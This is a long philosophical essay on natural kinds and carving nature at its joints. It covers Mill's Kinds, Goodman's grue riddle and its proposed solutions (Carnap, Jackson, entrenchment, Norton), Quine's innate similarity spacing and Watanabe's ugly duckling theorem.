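# Natural kinds, real patterns and carving nature at its joints

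## What it means to carve nature at its joints

In philosophy, carving nature at its joints means sorting things along divisions that the world already has. A natural kind is a grouping that reflects these divisions, and not only the interests of the people doing the sorting. The usual examples are chemical elements such as gold and particles such as electrons. Biological species were once the model case, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) lists them as controversial. Philosophers still disagree about whether natural kinds exist and what would make a grouping one.

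The image comes from Plato's *Phaedrus*. Socrates, discussing how to speak well about love, says that a speaker should gather scattered particulars under one idea, to define the subject, and then divide it again "where the natural joints are" (in Harold North Fowler's 1914 translation), without breaking any part as a bad carver would. This advice assumes that the joints exist before anyone cuts, so a carver who misses them has done a worse job by a standard that nobody chose. Socrates applies the method to madness, which he divides into left-hand and right-hand parts like those of a body, though it is much less obvious that madness has joints than that an animal's body does.

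Gold seems a better grouping than the things within three metres of a certain desk. Green seems better than grue. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the predicate "grue", which is true of things examined before a date t if they are green and of all other things if they are blue. Being electrically charged seems better than being electrically charged and not part of a fish, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*. Most people judge these three pairs the same way without instruction, but it is hard to say what they are responding to.

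Carving nature at its joints may involve more than one thing, and a good grouping may have to do more than yield true predictions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* gives the example of gold. Someone who learns that a lump is gold can infer that it dissolves in mercury at room temperature and that most acids do not affect it. Someone who learns that a thing lies within three metres of the desk learns roughly where it is, perhaps its temperature, and little else. Grouping together positively charged things that are not part of a fish does yield true predictions, since they all attract negatively charged things. But the exclusion has no point, because charged particles inside a fish behave like all the others, and a physicist who wrote it into a law would leave out cases where the same law holds.

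### Kinds, properties and predicates

A predicate is a word or phrase that is true of some things and not of others, such as "is green". Its extension is the set of things it is true of. A property is a feature that things have, such as greenness, and a kind is a grouping whose members belong together. Kinds and properties are closely related, but not every property defines a kind. A laptop and a pineapple might both have a mass of one kilogram, to use an example from Khalidi's *Natural Kinds* (2023), but they need have nothing else of interest in common. Samples of beryllium, by contrast, share a cluster of properties, including atomic number 4 and a certain melting point and ionisation energy.

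For any set, one could stipulate a predicate that is true of its members and of nothing else. If the set is finite, the predicate can list them, as "is this cup, or the Moon, or Julius Caesar" does for a set of three things. With n objects there are 2ⁿ sets, so ten objects give 1,024 possible extensions, and three hundred give more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Infinite sets can't be listed, and no human language has enough phrases to cover them all, but the claim is about possible predicates. Not every predicate, however, has a set as its extension. "Is a set that is not a member of itself" has none, because such a set would belong to itself exactly if it did not. A predicate is gerrymandered when it has a definite extension whose members seem to have nothing relevant in common.

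David Lewis, whose work in the 1980s set the terms for much of the current debate, counted every set of actual and possible objects as a property. He wrote that properties "carve reality at the joints—and everywhere else as well" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*). Sharing a property then means almost nothing. Take ten objects, among them two gold rings and a sandwich. Of the 1,024 sets they can form, 256 contain both rings, since each of the other eight objects may be in or out. The same number contain a given ring and the sandwich. By this count, no two things are more alike than any other two. If some groupings are better than others, it cannot be because they are sets, since every grouping is a set.

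### Why induction depends on the grouping

Induction, the inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, needs a ranking of this kind. If a chemist heats several samples of phosphorus in air and they all catch fire, the chemist expects the next sample to do the same. Each sample also belongs to the union of phosphorus and sandwiches, an example of an arbitrary group from Magnus (2015), *John Stuart Mill on Taxonomy and Natural Kinds*. The observations fit "all phosphorus burns like this" and "all phosphorus-or-sandwiches burns like this" equally well, but nobody thinks the chemist has learnt anything about sandwiches. Since the two inferences have the same form, the difference must come from the predicates.

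A predicate is projectible when its observed instances support the prediction that further cases will be the same. Khalidi defines P as projectible relative to a second predicate Q if one can legitimately infer "x is Q" from "x is P". For example, one can infer that x melts at 1560 K from "x is beryllium", but one can infer little from "x has pink flowers" beyond the fact that x has flowers.

John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic* (1843), explained why some classes are so much more fruitful than others. White things, he thought, have nothing in common except their whiteness and whatever follows from it, such as not being transparent. What Mill called a real Kind differs from every other class by "an indeterminate multitude of properties not derivable from one another". Generations of chemists had studied sulphur and phosphorus without exhausting what all samples of each have in common,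 and they were fully confident that new experiments would reveal more. As Magnus explains, these shared properties justify the chemist's inference. A few diagnostic marks identify a lump as phosphorus, and if phosphorus is a Kind, the lump will share countless further properties with the samples in the laboratory.

Mill also proposed a way to test whether a class is a Kind. For flat-nosed animals, the test is whether they have any properties in common beyond those that all animals have and those that a flat nose implies. If a flat nose turned out to mark an unlimited number of other peculiarities, flat-nosed animals would be a Kind. We therefore have to investigate to find out which classes are Kinds.

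This identifies the difference but doesn't quite explain why so many separate properties occur together. Mill could point to a common cause where the properties had one, but he held that the ultimate properties of things must occur together without any cause connecting them. Fabian Franklin and Christine Ladd Franklin objected in 1888 that the explanation need not stop there. They proposed, as Magnus recounts, that either general laws connect the properties, as when the behaviour of sodium follows from its molecular constitution, or the members have a common origin, as animals of one species do. But if all the properties of sodium follow from a few of them, then they *are* derivable from one another, and Mill's best examples of Kinds fail his own definition. The observation that some classes reward further study and others do not still seems to hold.

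### Three questions that run together

Arguments about natural kinds tend to mix three questions: whether some groupings are objectively privileged over others, how anyone could know which ones are, and what makes a word refer to a privileged grouping rather than some other set.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. On a common reading, John Locke allowed that things might fall into real species according to their imperceptible inner structure, but thought science ill-equipped to find out. If he was right, the world may well have joints that people's classifications miss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives jade as an example of a supposed mineral kind that is not one, because people use the name for two distinct minerals. Each mineral may be a real kind, even though "jade" refers to neither in particular.

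People can also refer to a kind before they know what distinguishes it. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the clear, drinkable liquid its inhabitants call "water" has a different chemical composition, which he labelled XYZ. He concluded that their word and ours refer to different stuff, even if speakers on both planets would describe it in the same way. If he is right, people were referring to H₂O long before any chemist knew what water was made of, because their word applied to certain samples and to whatever is the same liquid as those samples. Lewis went further and made objective naturalness part of the theory of reference. On his view, when several sets fit a speaker's use of a word equally well, the more natural one is more eligible to be its meaning. One could accept that there are natural kinds and still reject this theory of meaning.

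The usual evidence that a grouping is privileged is its success in science. Scientific categories let people predict, explain and build things, and Khalidi sets out an argument that this would be a fluke if the categories didn't match real divisions. Opponents can point to discarded kinds such as phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning bodies gave off. Chakravartty (2022), in *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism*, observes that both sides accept that scientific categories succeed but disagree about why.

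### Realism, conventionalism and pluralism

Realism about kinds is the view that some groupings are objectively privileged, whatever anyone thinks or wants. In Chakravartty's version, kinds exist independently of anyone's thinking that they do. This can include kinds that involve minds, because although many mental properties exist only where there are minds, what they are need not depend on how anyone classifies them. Money is different, since nothing is money unless people treat it as money. Some philosophers use "realism" for the stronger claim that a kind is an entity over and above its members. Khalidi keeps that dispute separate, which seems right, because one can hold that all beryllium atoms are objectively alike and still deny that there is a further thing, beryllium itself, to which they belong.

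Conventionalism about kinds is the view that groupings are privileged by the choices, habits or purposes of the people who use them. M. H. Towry gave an early and clear statement of it in an 1887 attack on Mill. Towry wrote that many things are alike in being white, and many are alike in the several respects that make something a horse, but nature contains neither the class of white things nor the class of horses: "We made both." Towry accepts that the likenesses exist but denies that nature has gathered the like things into classes. Magnus replies on Mill's behalf that we would then have no more ground for generalising from samples of phosphorus than from samples of phosphorus-or-sandwiches. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks all groupings are equally arbitrary. It has less force against a conventionalist who says that people single out phosphorus because they want to predict things,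 and that their predictions succeed because the likenesses are real. The Franklins' position was close to this kind of conventionalism. They conceded that every category is an intellectual creation but denied that it could be merely that.

Pluralism about kinds is the view that several conflicting groupings of the same things can be equally legitimate. An earthworm belongs with the other animals if we sort by ancestry, but with the fungi and bacteria that also live on decaying matter if we sort by ecological role, and neither class contains the other. A monist, who believes in a single correct division, can accept overlapping kinds only where one falls wholly inside another, as uranium-238 falls inside uranium. Pluralism is compatible with realism, since the world might have more joints than anyone has use for, and also with conventionalism, since different purposes would yield different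 groupings. Writers on the subject often note that British and American butchers cut up the same animal differently. This example supports realist pluralism less than it seems to, because butchers make a T-bone steak by sawing through a vertebra, as Plato's bad carver would, rather than by cutting at a joint.

### Some information theory

More recent accounts of good groupings borrow three notions from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and of recording data.

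Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is, in bits. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits. A good code can record a thousand tosses of the biased coin in about 470 binary digits on average, but it needs a thousand digits for the fair coin.

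Mutual information measures how much one variable tells about another. It is the entropy of X minus the entropy that remains, on average, once Y is known:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and reports the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten. The report reduces uncertainty about the toss from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits, so the report and the toss have a mutual information of about 0.53 bits. Two separate fair coins have a mutual information of 0.

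Conditional independence concerns three variables. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if, once Z is known, neither tells anything more about the other:

p(x, y | z) = p(x | z) p(y | z).

A bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it twice. For an observer who does not know which coin it is, a head on the first toss raises the probability of a head on the second from 50% to 82%. Knowing which coin it is makes the first toss useless for predicting the second. If it is the 90% coin, the chance of heads on the second toss is 90% whatever happened on the first.

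The coin in this example corresponds only roughly to one of Mill's Kinds. The properties of a sample are informative about one another largely because each is informative about what the sample is. But phosphorus has a white form, which can catch fire spontaneously in air, and a red form, which is far more stable, so a sample's colour helps predict whether it will catch fire even when we already know the element.

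The natural abstraction hypothesis, a recent claim from artificial intelligence research, is that the world can be summarized compactly at a high level and that many different minds will come to use the same summaries. Its plausibility depends partly on the older dispute over whether a grouping is good because of how the world is or because of our habits and purposes. If habits and purposes make a grouping good, minds that differ in them have less reason to converge.

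## Grue and the new riddle of induction

Goodman posed the riddle in a 1946 paper and gave it its familiar form in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). People who have seen many green emeralds expect the next one to be green. Goodman argued that, on a simple and attractive view of evidence, their observations equally support a generalisation that implies the next emerald will be blue. David Hume had asked in the eighteenth century why past regularities should continue at all. Goodman's riddle arises even for someone sure that they will, because the observations fit many regularities that can't all continue.

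### What "grue" means

For a fixed future date t, the table shows which green and blue things are grue and which are "bleen", Goodman's companion word with the colours swapped.

| | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Examined before t | grue | bleen |
| Not examined before t | bleen | grue |

Nothing has to change colour to be grue. A green emerald that a jeweller examined last year is grue, and it will still be grue after t, because the date of the examination won't have changed. A blue sapphire that nobody digs up until after t is already grue. Some writers define "grue" differently, as green before t and blue afterwards, so that a grue thing turns blue at t. Chart (1997), in *The New Riddle of Induction*, warns that this is not the original definition and that some solutions work only for the altered one. If all emeralds were grue in Goodman's sense, everyone who looked for emeralds before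 t would, strangely, have found only green ones and left all the blue ones in the ground.

The choice of date is arbitrary. *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (Dorst 2014) used the start of 2020. Emeralds have stayed green since then, which refutes the grue hypothesis for that date but not for any date still in the future.

### The argument

In *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, Speaks (2006) sets out the inductions for green and grue side by side, each with a thousand emeralds.

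1. For any predicates A and B, observed As that are B confirm "all As are B", and the degree of confirmation depends only on the logical form of the statements.
2. The thousand emeralds examined so far are all green.
3. People examined all of them before t, so they are all grue as well.
4. The thousand emeralds therefore confirm "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" to the same degree.
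5. Of an emerald that nobody examines before t, "all emeralds are green" implies that it is green, and "all emeralds are grue" implies that it is blue.

The rule in the first premise thus gives equal support to two predictions that cannot both be true. One could replace blue with red, or with any other property, and the observations would support that prediction too. The rule is therefore useless, because it lets a thousand green emeralds support any prediction about the next one.

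Most philosophers blame the first premise. In deductive logic, form is enough to make an inference valid. From "all As are B" and "this is an A" you can infer "this is a B", whatever A and B stand for. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap hoped to build a logic of probability that was formal in a similar way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction* says Carnap's attempt to do this in purely syntactical terms failed, and uses Goodman's riddle to illustrate why.

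The idea that a pattern can continue in more than one way was already familiar in 1955. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it is 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, traces the general worry through Hume and the logician W. Stanley Jevons, who in 1874 discussed numerical patterns that break down. On Norton's account, Goodman added an argument, which depends on bleen, that no theory of induction could have grounds for preferring green to grue.

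### The same problem with probabilities

A Bayesian, who represents degrees of belief as probabilities and revises them by Bayes's theorem, does not need the crude rule in the first premise. But the evidence still fails to separate green from grue. Let E be the observation that the emeralds examined before t were green. Then

P(all green | E) / P(all grue | E) = [P(E | all green) / P(E | all grue)] × [P(all green) / P(all grue)].

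The first ratio on the right, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more probable the evidence E is under one hypothesis than under the other. E has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, so the ratio is 1 and the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it.

Suppose someone initially gives "all emeralds are green" a probability of 10% and "all emeralds are grue" a probability of 0.1%. The remaining 89.9% goes to the hypothesis that each emerald is green or not as if by the toss of a fair coin. Ten emeralds then turn out to be green. Under the coin hypothesis, the probability of this was only 1 in 1,024, so that hypothesis drops to about 0.9%. The green hypothesis rises to about 98.2%, and the grue hypothesis to about 1%. The evidence confirms the grue hypothesis, which is now almost ten times as probable as it was, but the green hypothesis is still 100 times as probable as the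 grue one. Another thousand green emeralds would not change that ratio. Someone who had started with the first two probabilities swapped would now be about 98% sure that all emeralds are grue.

Commenters on a forum post called *Bayes Slays Goodman's Grue* disputed its title. One pointed out that Bayes's theorem works the same way for both hypotheses, which differ only in their priors, the probabilities that someone assigns before seeing the evidence. One might give the green hypothesis a higher prior because it is simpler, but another commenter asked which language we should use to measure simplicity, since grue would be easier to write than green in some languages. Norton mentions the option of giving the grue hypothesis a prior of zero. No evidence could then raise its probability, even if every emerald found after t turned out to be blue.

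The priors must also keep the total probability of the grue hypotheses small, not just rank each one below the green hypothesis, because there are so many of them. If there is one for each of the 36,525 days of the next century, and each is a hundredth as probable as the green hypothesis, together they are about 365 times as probable as it is. Someone with these priors would expect tomorrow's emerald to be green but would be more than 99% sure that an emerald first examined a hundred years from now will be blue.

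### Does it matter that "grue" mentions a date?

The definition of "grue" contains a date, while the definition of "green" seems not to. Carnap therefore proposed restricting induction to purely qualitative predicates, whose meaning involves no particular time, place or object. Predicates whose meaning does involve one are called positional.

Goodman replied that this depends on which words one starts with. To people whose basic colour words were "grue" and "bleen", we would have to define "green" as applying to a thing examined before t if it is grue, and to any other thing if it is bleen. The green column of the table shows this, with grue in the upper cell and bleen in the lower. To these people, "green" is the contrived word with a date in its definition. Norton emphasises that the correspondence is exact, since swapping "green" with "grue" and "blue" with "bleen" throughout turns the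 definitions of one pair into the definitions of the other. Speakers of the other language can therefore find in "grue" any formal virtue that we find in "green".

In 1960, Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein tried to show that "grue" is positional whatever language one speaks. As Dorst recounts, they argued that a painter can represent green with a single pigment but needs two to represent grue, one before the date and one after it. Goodman answered that a painter could just as well adopt black-and-white cross-hatching as the sign for grue. If this is against the rules because painters don't normally do it, then custom excludes it.

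This reply is more convincing against arguments that appeal to pictures than against those that appeal to instruments. A commenter on the forum post observed that a device that sorts things into green and blue only has to respond to photon energy, while one that sorts them into grue and bleen also needs a clock. That looks like a difference between the properties themselves. To resist this conclusion, a defender of the symmetry has to say that "energy" is also just our word, and that speakers of the other language have a counterpart that switches at t. They would then need counterparts for "clock" and "photon" too, and it isn't obvious where this would stop.

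Carnap's restriction would also allow some bad inductions. In Goodman's example, the first few men we question in a room are all third sons. This gives us little reason to think that every man in the room is a third son, even though "third son" doesn't refer to a date.

### Jackson's counterfactual condition

Frank Jackson argued in 1975 that there is no need to sort predicates into good and bad ones, because the fault lies in the relation between the sample and the property. Suppose every lobster someone has seen was red because it had been cooked. Anyone who knows that these lobsters would not have been red if they had not been cooked should not conclude that all lobsters are red. In general, Jackson held, Fs that are both H and G do not support "all Fs are G" if we know that they would not have been G had they not been H.

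For grue, H is the property of being examined before t. An emerald that a jeweller examined yesterday would still have been green if nobody had examined it before t, because looking at a stone doesn't affect its colour. But it would have been bleen rather than grue, since a green thing that nobody examines before t is bleen. Jackson's condition therefore blocks the induction to "all emeralds are grue" while allowing the one to "all emeralds are green".

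Dorst points out that this works only with Goodman's definition. If "grue" meant green before t and blue afterwards, an unexamined emerald would be green today and hence grue, like the examined ones. Jackson's condition would then exclude nothing unless we already knew that emeralds would not turn blue.

Even with the right definition, the 1975 condition permits some inferences it should block. Goodman's word "emerose" applies to emeralds examined before t and to roses not examined before t. Every emerose seen so far is green and would have been green if nobody had looked at it, so the condition permits the conclusion that the roses we examine after t will be green. Jackson later strengthened the condition to require that the things in the sample would still have belonged to the same class if they had not been examined. Emeroses fail this test, since the emeralds in the sample would not have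 been emeroses if nobody had examined them before t.

A more serious objection is that believers in grue can assert the opposite counterfactuals. They can say that the jeweller's emerald, left unexamined, would have been blue and therefore still grue. Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, distinguishes two readings of this claim. If they use "would have been" in the usual sense, they are claiming that a stone's colour depends on whether somebody looks at it, and our theory of light and minerals counts against that. Or they may judge similarity between possible worlds differently. On the standard analysis, a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours where its antecedent holds. Believers in grue might count a world where the emerald is unexamined and blue as more similar to ours than one where it is unexamined and green. Dorst thinks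 this restores the symmetry. Warren replies that people who used "similar" in this way would mean something different by it than we do, so they would not be disagreeing with us.

Warren seems right that it is a factual mistake to claim that looking at stones affects their colour. But his argument relies on our theory of light and minerals, which scientists also had to build from observations. Warren accepts that this knowledge needs its own explanation and expects it to come from inference to the best explanation, a different kind of reasoning from projecting a sample. That only helps if a theory on which colours don't depend on examination is the better explanation, and we still need a reason to think it is.

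### Entrenchment

Goodman proposed that a predicate is projectible if it is entrenched, meaning that people have often used it, successfully or not, to make predictions about new cases. He used entrenchment to choose between conflicting hypotheses that have some positive instances, no counterexamples and cases still to be checked, such as "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue." People have projected "green" far more often than "grue," so entrenchment favors the green hypothesis. Entrenchment belongs to the class of things a predicate picks out, so a newly coined synonym for "green" would be as well entrenched as "green."

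This makes Goodman an unusual conventionalist about kinds, since nobody chose the convention. Goodman spoke of "chance choices sanctified by habit". Dorst reconstructs the reasoning from Goodman's reply to Barker and Achinstein as follows. Any test for good predicates other than habit can be given a deviant reading on which "grue" passes. We rule out the deviant reading because it isn't how we normally use the words, so the test already depends on habit, and we may as well appeal to habit directly.

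New scientific terms are an obvious difficulty for Goodman's appeal to entrenchment. When Marie and Pierre Curie introduced the word "radioactive" in 1898, it had no history of use. Neither did a rival predicate that applies to things examined before 1900 if they are radioactive and to all other things if they are not. Physicists generalised with "radioactive" at once and never considered the rival. Goodman allowed a new predicate to inherit entrenchment from older and broader ones to which it is suitably related, so "radioactive" could perhaps inherit it from the long practice of ascribing physical properties to elements. But we then need a reason to count radioactivity, and not its rival, as a property of that kind.

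It is also unclear why past use should matter. If a community had always projected "grue", the term would be well entrenched, and under Goodman's rule its members should expect blue emeralds after t. If the emeralds turned out to be green, the members would be wrong despite their long habit. Dorst separates two tasks. Entrenchment may distinguish the inductions we accept from those we reject, but most philosophers also want to know what makes the accepted ones good. Goodman thought this demand was confused. He held that we justify rules and particular inferences, in deduction as in induction, by adjusting them until they agree with each other, and that no further justification is possible. Nor was he persuaded by Quine's suggestion that natural selection gave us our sense of which things are alike, because until t, creatures that project "grue" do exactly as well as creatures that project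 "green".

Dorst's own objection is harder to answer on Goodman's terms. To find out which class is entrenched, we have to know which class people have used the word "green" to refer to. But everything people correctly called green before t had been examined before t, so it was also grue, and past use fits both classes equally well. Replying that people obviously meant green assumes that the class of green things is the better candidate, which is what entrenchment was supposed to explain.

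### Norton's reply

Norton accepts that "green" and "grue" are interchangeable in their definitions, and asks how much else about them is interchangeable. He considers the case where some fact distinguishes the green description of the world from the grue one, and the case where no fact does.

In ordinary life, many facts break the symmetry between green and grue. Norton gives the example that gems of one type generally share physical properties such as colour, but not properties like grue. This fact supports the inference from some green emeralds to all of them, but not the corresponding inference about grue. Other theories of induction use the asymmetry differently. Quine allowed us to project "green" because it is a natural kind term in our wider science, and a follower of Lewis could say that greenness is a more natural property than grueness. Norton doesn't think any of these theories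 is free of problems, but the problems predate Goodman.

The defender of grue can answer that these facts have grue-like counterparts too. Suppose the rival language replaces every scientific term, including "natural kind", "same colour" and "physical property", with a counterpart that switches over at t. Then no scientific fact favours green over grue. Norton responds that at this point there may be nothing left to disagree about. The two accounts differ only by a systematic change of vocabulary, and physicists usually conclude that two such descriptions describe the same thing, just as 1 inch and 2.54 centimetres are the same length. Any remaining difference between the green world and the grue world could not be stated in either language.

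Norton has not found a simple way to extend the swap of green and blue to all of physics, and offers a different transformation to illustrate a complete one. Suppose that at t every length and every duration doubles and every mass halves. The speed of light, Planck's constant and the laws of physics stay the same, except for the laws of gravity, which Norton sets aside. Green light with a frequency of 550 terahertz drops to 275 terahertz, which is infrared. But clocks now run at half speed, and every prism and eye has changed to match, so no measurement could reveal the difference. Norton says the emeralds we have seen support both the claim that emeralds will still reflect light at 550 terahertz and the claim that they will reflect it at 275. This does no harm, in Norton's view, because the two claims describe the same world in different units.

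A second example shows how much one has to remove from the world to get this result. Suppose that emeralds are shaped like right hands, left hands or spheres, and call an emerald "reft-handed" if it is right-handed and examined before t, or left-handed and not examined before t. Ordinarily we could tell the two properties apart with a glove, because a glove that fits one right-handed emerald fits them all, but a glove that fits a reft-handed emerald examined before t will not fit one examined later. To remove this difference, Norton has to put each emerald in a separate space that no glove can leave, with laws that do not distinguish left from right. It then makes no sense to ask whether emeralds in two different spaces have the same handedness, so "all emeralds are right-handed" and "all emeralds are reft-handed" both mean only that no emerald is a sphere.

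Norton's argument is persuasive against the claim that all theories of induction must fail for the same reason. It is less helpful for explaining how we learnt the facts that break the symmetry. We learnt that gems of a type share their properties by examining some gems and generalising, and Norton grants that this leads back to further inductions in gemology and chemistry. He regards this as the old problem of induction.

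Goodman's argument still refutes any theory that projects whatever predicate it is given. Norton concedes that unrestricted enumerative induction fails, because it cannot use the facts that distinguish green from grue. A workable theory has to draw on something besides logical form, and the facts that Norton draws on already involve a way of sorting things. He relies, for example, on the claim that gems of one type share their colour. Emerald is a variety of the mineral beryl, which also comes in blue, as aquamarine, and in pink, as morganite. If the type is beryl, its members have much the same hardness but not the same colour. If the type is emerald, they do share a colour, but only because gemologists do not call a beryl an emerald unless it is green. We therefore need to know which groupings of stones go with which properties before we can use Norton's claim.

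## Innate similarity and the appeal to evolution

In the 1969 essay "Natural Kinds", the American philosopher and logician W. V. Quine argued that we are born responding to some things as more alike than others, and that natural selection helps explain why this leads to true predictions. Two green emeralds strike us as alike in colour, while a green one and a blue one do not, even if both are grue. If evolution has made such impressions roughly reliable, we start out with a rough sense of which groupings go with which properties, and this is part of what Norton assumes in replying to Goodman.

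### Ravens and emeralds

Quine begins with a puzzle that Carl Hempel published in 1945. *On the Equivalence of Goodman's and Hempel's Paradoxes* explains that it follows from two principles about evidence. According to Nicod's condition, a thing that is both F and G confirms "all Fs are Gs". According to the equivalence condition, whatever confirms a statement also confirms any logically equivalent statement. "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". A green leaf is neither black nor a raven, so it confirms the second statement and therefore also the first. This means we could gather evidence that all ravens are black without observing any ravens.

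Quine attributes Hempel's puzzle to the predicates involved. "Raven" and "black" are projectible, so a black raven supports "all ravens are black" and indirectly supports the equivalent statement, "all non-black things are non-ravens". But "non-black" and "non-raven" are not projectible, so a green leaf supports neither statement. The complement of a projectible predicate, which is true of everything the predicate is not true of, need not be projectible. Samples of beryllium share a melting point, for example, but things that are not beryllium share almost nothing. On this account, Hempel's puzzle is another case of Goodman's, since a form of inference that works for some predicates fails for others.

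This diagnosis is plausible, but the raven paradox does not require it. Many Bayesians accept that the leaf is evidence, but only very weak evidence. Suppose there are 100 ravens and a million other things that are not black, and either all the ravens are black or exactly one is white. If we pick a raven at random and it is black, the odds that all ravens are black rise by about 1%. If we pick a non-black thing at random and it is not a raven, the odds rise by about 0.0001%. On this view, we ignore leaves because they provide almost no evidence. This explanation does not work for grue, because every green emerald examined so far fits the green and grue hypotheses equally well.

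The computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a way around the puzzle in *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987). A baby learning to talk presumably takes a black raven to support "all ravens are black", but lacks the language to state the equivalent claim about non-black things. McCarthy suggested that a robot could form its hypotheses in a similarly limited language.

### Kinds, similarity and logic

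For Quine, "kind" and "similar" express more or less the same notion. Two things are similar if they are two of a kind. We can also say that a is more similar to b than to c if a and b share more kinds than a and c do, though this only works if the number of kinds is finite.

Defining kinds by similarity is harder. Suppose a kind is a set whose members all resemble one another, and nothing outside the set resembles all of them as much. Quine, following Goodman, considers the set of everything that is red and round, red and wooden, or round and wooden. Any two members share at least one of these three features. But the set includes yellow croquet balls and red rubber balls and leaves out yellow rubber balls, so nobody would call it a kind. Goodman gives a simpler example in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972). One disc is half red and half blue, another half blue and half yellow, and a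 third half yellow and half red. Any two discs share a colour, but no colour appears on all three.

We can't define similarity in purely logical terms either. Logical words such as "not", "and", "all" and "is identical to" apply to every object in the same way, so a purely logical statement stays true if we swap any two objects. A relation defined with these words alone must hold between every pair of distinct things or between no such pair, whereas similarity is supposed to hold between some pairs and not others.

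### The ugly duckling theorem

Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969 that counting shared properties cannot measure similarity if every class counts as a property, as the example of the gold rings and the sandwich suggested. His result is known as the ugly duckling theorem because it implies that a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

Four objects, a, b, c and d, form 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 classes, including the empty one, because a class may contain or leave out each object. A class that contains both a and b may still contain or leave out c and d, so there are four such classes: {a, b}, {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and {a, b, c, d}. This count does not depend on what a and b are like, so every pair shares exactly four classes. With n objects, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² classes. Every pair is also jointly missing from four of the 16 classes, so counting those does not distinguish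 one pair from another either. Goodman does the same calculation but leaves out the empty class, which gives 15 classes.

Even if we compare birds by counting features, such as being white or having a long neck, rather than classes, we have to choose which features to count.

| | White | Long neck | White if and only if long-necked |
|---|---|---|---|
| White swan | yes | yes | yes |
| Black swan | no | yes | no |
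| Grey duckling | no | no | yes |

If we go by whiteness and neck length, the white swan agrees with the black swan on one feature and with the duckling on none. Suppose that some people's basic features are instead whiteness and the feature in the last column, which they call "matched". For them, the white swan agrees with the duckling on one feature and with the black swan on none. We may complain that "matched" is an artificial compound of colour and neck length, but they can reply that "long-necked" is just as artificial, since it means "white if and only if matched". We could avoid choosing between the two pairs of features by counting all 16 features that can be built from whiteness and neck length with "and", "or" and "not", but then any two of these birds agree on exactly eight.

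The exchange closely resembles the one about green and grue, in which each side can define the other's words in its own terms. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) treated grue and the ugly duckling as examples of the same kind of relativity and proved a general theorem covering both.

To get unequal similarities, we have to give some properties more weight than others. If {a, b} counts for ten and every other class for one, a and b score 13 and every other pair scores 4. Someone else could put the extra weight on {a, c}, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either choice. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) proposes giving more weight to classes that can be generated by shorter computer programs. The weights then depend on which programming language we choose.

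### Goodman's case against similarity

Goodman thought that no fixed weights would work, because importance changes "with every shift of context and interest". At an airport check-in, a bystander may notice the size and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about their destinations and owners. Two glasses of colourless liquid look more like each other than like a glass of red liquid. But if one colourless liquid is water, the other is hydrochloric acid, and the red liquid is water with a drop of vegetable dye, a thirsty person should group the two glasses of water together.

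Specifying a respect of similarity removes the ambiguity, but it also makes the word "similar" unnecessary. To say that two bags are similar in weighing 20 kilograms is just to say that both weigh 20 kilograms. Goodman compares similarity with motion, which also makes sense only relative to something. But we still need the word "moves" after we specify a frame of reference.

Goodman also denied that similarity explains induction, because the future will be like the past in some way whatever happens. Suppose an experimenter has plotted several measurements that lie on a straight line. If the next measurement doesn't lie on that line, some curve will still pass through it and all the earlier points, so it will be like them in lying on that curve. Goodman suspected instead that our habits of induction determine which things we find similar.

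The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin reached a related conclusion in 1985. They pointed out that plums and lawnmowers share any number of attributes, since both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, less than 10,001 kilograms, and so on. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) recounts their view that people's theories about things help determine which attributes count, so similarity is at least as much a consequence as a cause of our having coherent concepts.

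These arguments refute the idea that a single similarity score holds for all purposes. They are less damaging to Quine, who can accept that the weights an adult gives to different features vary with the task. His view requires only that some weights are in place before a creature has learnt anything.

### Why learning needs an innate spacing

Suppose a trainer rewards an animal for pressing a lever when it sees a red circle. The next thing the animal sees will differ from the first, at least in its position or the time of day, so to benefit from the training, the animal must treat some new things as like the old one. Quine says that a pink ellipse will draw the response more readily than a blue triangle will. An innate spacing of qualities is an unlearnt tendency to generalise more readily between some stimuli than between others. One can picture it as a set of distances, with red circles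 closer to pink ellipses than to blue triangles.

Without a spacing, which makes some situations count as more alike than others, a reward for one response would strengthen that response equally in every situation. Quine wrote that if an individual is to learn at all, "differences in degree of similarity must ..." (quoted in Patricia Churchland's *How Quine Perceives Perceptual Similarity*). Training can change the spacing later. For example, a child may come to treat edible and poisonous mushrooms as very different even though they look alike. But that training must itself generalise from examples, so it needs an earlier spacing, and the first spacing therefore cannot be learned.

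Quine insisted that an innate spacing of qualities is compatible with empiricism, and he seems right. Behaviourists, who explained behaviour by training and avoided talk of innate ideas, also relied on facts about which stimuli an animal treats as alike. The argument shows only that every learner, even one that generalised from green things to grue things, starts with some spacing. It leaves open what that spacing is and whether all learners share it.

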